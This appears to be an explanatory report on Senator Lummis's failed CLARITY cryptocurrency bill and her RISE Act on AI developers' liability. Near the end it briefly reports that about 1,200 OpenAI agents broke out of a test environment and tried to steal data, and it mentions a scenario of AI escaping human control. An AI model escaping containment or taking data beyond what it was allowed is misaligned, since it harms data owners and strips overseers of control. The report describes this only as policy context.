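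Policy also changes with the president. The SEC pursued the industry aggressively under Biden and changed course radically under Trump, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). That gives companies a reason to want a statute even while friendly regulators are in charge. The CLARITY Act would split oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, with most of it going to the CFTC, by far the smaller agency. Critics told NPR that the industry wanted the weaker supervisor, but executives denied this. Both sides have a point, because the CFTC would get powers over this trading that no federal agency now has, but it would need far more staff to use them well.

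### The CLARITY Act fails

The House passed the bill on 17 July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. All 216 Republicans who voted and 78 Democrats supported it, according to Congress Docket's *House Roll Call 199* (2025). In the Senate, Lummis and three other Republicans on the Banking Committee released a separate draft that July. It reused the title of her 2022 bill with Gillibrand and that bill's concept of an "ancillary asset". A committee vote planned for January 2026 was called off after Coinbase, the largest American exchange, withdrew its support, partly over limits on stablecoin rewards.

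The committee finally approved the bill on 14 May 2026 by 15 votes to 9, with the Democrats Ruben Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks joining all 13 Republicans (Coinspeaker, 2026). The same day, the committee also rejected, 13–11, an amendment by Chris Van Hollen that would have barred the president, vice president and members of Congress from owning or taking part in cryptocurrency businesses. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said the amendment was out of order and its allegations against the Trump family were unproven.

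Trump disclosed more than $1.4 billion in income from his cryptocurrency businesses for 2025 (Kim, 2026, *CLARITY Act Senate Vote Delayed to September*). Democrats did not want to pass rules for an industry that was enriching the president who would appoint its regulators. Lummis brokered ethics language that Trump accepted, but Democrats and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, had concerns about it. Tillis and Gallego sent the White House a counterproposal in late July. Majority Leader John Thune put off the first floor vote until after the August recess.

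The extra weeks produced no deal. On 8 September two Democratic aides told Everett that there had been little movement on their party's main demand, ethics rules covering the president and his family (*Senate Republicans say crypto bill likely to fail*, 2026). Tillis predicted that the bill would fail unless the White House tried to resolve the disagreement. The White House released new ethics language before the vote, according to The Contrarian's *CLARITY Act Fails in the Senate* (2026), but it won over no Democrats.

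On 15 September the Senate rejected cloture on the motion to take up the bill, 49–50, with one senator not voting. The Republican noes were Jerry Moran, Josh Hawley, Susan Collins and Tillis. Some early reports named Rand Paul instead of Collins, but *The Fourth Republican 'No' Was Susan Collins* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) established from the official roll call that Paul voted yes. Tillis switched from yes to no at the end so that he could ask for a second vote, which Senate rules allow only a member of the winning side to do. Without his switch the tally would have been 50–49, still ten short of the 60 needed. Even a united Republican Party would have needed seven Democrats, and none voted yes, not even Gallego or Alsobrooks.

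Lummis said that Democrats "moved the goal posts" after the bill's backers had met their demands, according to the Associated Press. The record does not support her on ethics, since Van Hollen asked in May for limits on the president's cryptocurrency businesses and Democrats were still asking for them in September. Tillis's complaints also make it harder to dismiss the issue as a partisan pretext. She may be right about other parts of the bill, which was more than 600 pages long and included many changes by negotiators. Getting Trump to accept any restriction on his own business was also a real concession, even if it was not enough.

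She kept up the argument in October, when she accused Democrats of rejecting rules to protect money customers keep on exchanges, and in November, when she accused them of blocking action against "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which promoters talk up a token and then sell it. The bill contained such measures, but the vote was on whether to begin debate, as EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) points out. Senators never voted on those measures separately.

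The bill looks unlikely to be revived before the Congress ends on 3 January. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) shows no further vote on it through 1 December. The parts dividing authority between the SEC and the CFTC could return as separate bills, but Patrick Witt, a former White House adviser on cryptocurrency, has put the odds below 50 percent, according to Basis Desk. House Democrats Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer have raised the possibility of a new version in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027* (2026). Their party takes over the House committees in January, so that version would probably include stricter ethics rules than those Lummis negotiated.

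## How did Lummis come to AI liability, and what would her bill do?

On 12 June 2025, five days before the Senate passed the GENIUS Act, Lummis introduced a bill on AI liability, unrelated to cryptocurrency. It concerned who should pay when a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser relies on an AI system whose mistake harms a patient or client, a question the law does not settle.

The liability of professionals who use AI is fairly clear. A patient can sue for malpractice if a doctor was less careful than a competent colleague would have been, and the doctor can't avoid liability by blaming the computer. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

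The developer's liability is much less certain. Courts disagree about whether software is a "product", which matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. A developer can also argue that the doctor's decision caused the harm. The payments news site PYMNTS called the area murky and noted that states treat it differently.

Lummis responded with the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. The bill would give developers a safe harbor, meaning protection from liability if they meet stated conditions. The main condition is that they publish how they built, tested and instructed their systems.

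### How she got there

Lummis justified the bill in a series of posts on X, arguing that AI was spreading quickly through medicine, law and finance and that developers could not tell who was accountable when professionals used it (CryptoRank, *Lummis says the RISE Act protects AI developers from liability*, 2025). Her office added that differences between state laws discouraged investment in AI for professionals (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025).

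That is a case for the bill, but it doesn't explain why Lummis took it up. She does not appear to have named a lawsuit or constituent that prompted her, the way Troy Lake did on diesel trucks. She is a lawyer and sits on the Commerce Committee, which handles much of the Senate's work on AI. Five weeks before she introduced the bill, the committee questioned executives from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip company AMD and the data center company CoreWeave. According to Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Lummis asked how federal permits slowed the building of AI infrastructure, worried that natural gas policy changed with each administration, and asked whether Microsoft was exploring small nuclear reactors, which it was. Those are natural questions for a senator from an energy state, but they don't explain why she introduced a liability bill.

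Her other bills are a better clue. At the same hearing, Ted Budd of North Carolina mentioned the FREE Act, which he and Lummis were working on. It would create "permit-by-rule", under which the government publishes conditions in advance and a builder who meets them doesn't have to wait for an individual review. Her 2022 cryptocurrency bill would similarly have given companies lighter regulation if they disclosed basic facts about their tokens. The RISE Act applies the same approach to lawsuits.

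Lummis also had help from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit with very different worries. It is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly surpasses human ability and may escape human control. Kokotajlo wrote on X that his team had advised Lummis's office during the drafting and "tentatively" endorsed the bill, as VentureBeat (2025) reported.

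This may explain some unusual language in a bill about professional liability. The bill's findings, opening statements that explain it but don't create legal duties, mention artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, and say that AI "may significantly impact the future of human civilization". No public account establishes who wrote them. Lummis's own announcement did not mention superintelligence and focused on innovation, disclosure and professional autonomy. She came closest to Kokotajlo's concerns on X, where she wrote that "we can't let labs write the rules in the shadows." She has not said publicly how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is, so the findings are weak evidence of her own views of AI's dangers.

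### Who gets protection, and from what

The definitions in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) determine how far the immunity reaches. A "developer" is anyone who creates, trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design or intended uses, or sells it under their own name. If a medical software company builds a diagnostic tool on another company's language model, both could be developers. Each would have to meet the conditions for immunity, which could be hard for the software company if its supplier won't disclose how it trained the model.

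A "learned professional" must have specialized training, hold a license or similar authorization, and owe clients a duty of care. The person must also exercise independent judgment when using tools such as AI. If a doctor simply copied the AI's answer, a patient's lawyer might therefore argue that the doctor did not meet the definition and that the developer has no immunity. The bill does not specify whether the judgment requirement applies to how the person works in general or to what they did in the case at hand.

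The immunity covers "errors" that a product makes while a professional uses it to serve a client. One kind of error is a false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive or incomplete output or action that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. The other is a failure to do something the product claims, openly or by implication, to be able to do. An invented court case would be the first kind, and a transcription tool's omission of half of a medical consultation would be the second.

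Developers would remain liable for recklessness and willful misconduct. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, while recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious risk. A developer that carelessly failed to test its tool on older patients could therefore keep its immunity, but it would probably lose it if it knew the tool was dangerous for them and sold it anyway.

Drug law already has a milder version of this idea. In most states, a drug company can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor who prescribes the drug. But a patient can still sue over a badly made drug, even if the warning was adequate. Lummis's bill would go further by protecting a developer from claims about how it built the product as well as what it failed to disclose.

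### What developers must publish

Before deploying a product, the developer must publish two documents and keep them up to date. The first is a model card, which covers the product's training data sources, testing, performance, intended uses, limits and risk mitigations. It has to follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". That could push developers with weak model cards to improve them, but a thin model card will meet the requirement if the whole industry publishes thin ones.

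The second document is the model specification, which contains the instructions and guiding texts that a developer uses to set the product's behavior. It includes the system prompt, instructions that the AI receives before the user's question and that the user normally can't see. It also includes any "constitution" used in training and, if the developer trains on people's ratings of the AI's answers, the guidance given to those raters. OpenAI and Anthropic had published some such documents by 2025, but developers seldom release their instructions to raters.

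The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limits, how it fails and what it is suited for. This is probably the most useful requirement for a doctor choosing a diagnostic tool, because a system prompt may show that the developer told its AI to sound confident, but not how often the AI misses a tumor.

Developers may black out parts of the model specification, but only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and they must justify each redaction in writing. Kokotajlo feared that companies would still hide too much and wanted them to explain why each redaction served the public interest. A bigger weakness is that the bill assigns no agency to review the justifications, so an improper redaction might go unchallenged until someone is harmed and sues.

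### A missed deadline

The developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a "new and material failure mode", meaning an important new way the product goes wrong. Suppose a company sells a tool that helps physicians read chest scans. The company met all the conditions at launch, but on day 0 its engineers discover that the tool misses tumors in patients with scarred lungs. By day 30 the company has published no update. On day 40 a physician relies on the tool, it misses a tumor in such a patient, and the cancer spreads before anyone finds it.

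The company has missed its deadline, but it does not lose its immunity unless the missing update also "proximately causes" a harm after the deadline. This means the link between them must be close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. If a warning would have led the physician to order a second reading and catch the tumor, the company loses its immunity for that harm. The patient can then sue, but still has to prove their case under state law. If the physician never read such updates, or the tool missed the tumor because of an unrelated flaw, the company could keep its immunity. VentureBeat summarized the bill as ending immunity once a developer misses the deadline, which makes it sound stricter than it is.

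If the same thing happened on day 20, the company would have known about the flaw for almost three weeks but would still be within its 30 days. The patient could argue that keeping quiet about missed cancers was reckless. They could also cite the separate requirement to document "known" failure modes, which has no grace period. The text doesn't explain how the 30-day period and the documentation requirement interact, so a court would have to decide.

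Kokotajlo thought that 30 days could be too long in a crisis. Even outside a crisis, that is a long time for a tool that thousands of doctors use every day.

The physician's duty is the same on each of these days. They must use the care expected of a competent doctor, which includes checking the tool's output. This duty comes from existing malpractice law, which the bill doesn't change. Lummis's office presented the bill as clarifying the duty, but the bill's operative sections contain no such rule. If the physician took proper care on day 20 and still could not have seen the tumor, they are not negligent. The company may be immune, which could leave the patient with nobody to sue.

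### Too much for doctors, too little for states?

The best argument against the bill is that a patient could go uncompensated. Developers are also better placed than professionals to find patterns of mistakes, although professionals are better placed to notice a mistake in a particular case, since they know the client and can ask more questions. If a tool misses one tumor in every 10,000 scans and reads a million scans a year, it misses 100 a year. Most of its users will never see more than one of those cases, while the developer could collect them and fix the cause. Removing the threat of negligence suits weakens the developer's financial reason to do so.

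The immunity also extends to suits by people who aren't clients. If an engineer uses AI to design a bridge for a city and the bridge falls on a passerby, the immunity could block the passerby's claim against the developer. It could apply even though the passerby never hired the engineer or agreed to rely on the software, because the engineer was serving a client when the error occurred.

Anticipating criticism that the bill would let developers off, Lummis said that it "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" and would require disclosures that let professionals choose their tools wisely. The immunity does have limits. For example, it would not apply when a patient consults a chatbot at home, or to fraud. But within professional work, the bill would excuse developers for ordinary carelessness, which is the basis of many injury suits.

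The bill would not strictly require disclosure, because a developer could keep everything secret and accept the usual risk of being sued. Kokotajlo pointed out this loophole, and the companies with the most to hide might well use it. But many general-purpose models serve lawyers and doctors as well as the public, so a developer that wanted protection for professional uses would have to publish information useful to everyone. That helps explain why a group worried about superintelligence would support a bill about malpractice.

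The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, objects for another reason. Its *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* lists the RISE Act among bills that "function as a moratorium" by stopping states from making and enforcing their own AI laws. The bill does preempt, or override, some state law. A developer that qualifies for immunity is also immune from claims under state law, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use.

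But "moratorium" overstates the bill's effect. A state could still ban an AI product from its hospitals or require outside testing, because the bill covers only civil liability for errors. It could not, however, let its injured patients sue a qualifying developer for negligence. That would take a real power away from the states, which have traditionally made personal injury law.

### "A states' rights girl"

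Lummis introduced the bill while Congress was considering a much broader preemption. The House had attached a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove its version of the ban. Lummis voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis voted against. Her vote alone is weak evidence that she opposed the ban, because even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

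That December, as House Republicans tried to revive a federal moratorium on state AI regulation through a defense bill, Lummis told Semafor that a moratorium would be a mistake. She wanted a national standard as a "floor" and said states should be free to go further. Her example was Tennessee, which protects singers and songwriters from imitations of their voices and likenesses. She thought AI might eventually detect such fakes by itself, but that until then Washington should respect the state's wish to protect its artists.

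In 2026 she leaned further toward federal control. "I'm normally a states' rights girl," she told Raw Story, but she accepted that AI needed "a certain base level of protection". She reasoned that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. But she conceded that even supporters of some preemption disagreed on where to set the level, and that setting it was "not easy" (Raw Story, *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*).

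The RISE Act fits awkwardly with the idea of a federal floor, which usually means a minimum of public protection that states may add to. The bill would instead stop states from being stricter about developers' liability to clients. Lummis may have meant a guaranteed minimum of freedom for the industry, since she described the floor to Semafor as one that "allows AI to pursue the extent of its civilian capabilities". The bill is consistent with her remarks on that reading, but states could then "go further" only if they left that guaranteed freedom intact. She has not explained where that limit would be.

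In June 2026 two other members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### No cosponsors, and a change of direction

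The RISE Act went to the Commerce Committee the day Lummis introduced it and has made no visible progress since. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors, and LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2081* shows no companion bill in the House. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated on 3 August, includes only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act, which Lummis co-sponsored.

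The RISE Act was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025, but it has not become law. Unless Congress passes it in the next few weeks, it will lapse on 3 January 2027. The bill has no cosponsors, which is striking because Lummis found Democratic partners for so much of her cryptocurrency work. She seems to have devoted most of her remaining time and influence to the CLARITY Act.

Unlike Lummis's bill, the most prominent liability proposals in Congress by autumn 2026 would increase AI developers' liability. In October Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill followed an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment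 and tried to steal data. It would cover developers who failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and Lummis's bill would excuse negligence in professional settings. Kokotajlo, who had advised Lummis's office, warned at a Senate hearing just before the Hawley-Murphy bill's release that AI companies were racing to automate their own research.

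Trahan followed on 7 October with a draft called the CLAIM Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The RISE Act could leave third parties such as the passerby under the bridge without a claim against the developer.

The White House also said it preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, though experts doubted that existing law would cover agents acting on their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That preference makes Lummis's approach harder to win support for. If lawsuits take the place of regulation, giving developers immunity from them removes the main check on carelessness, and the RISE Act would replace that check only with disclosure.
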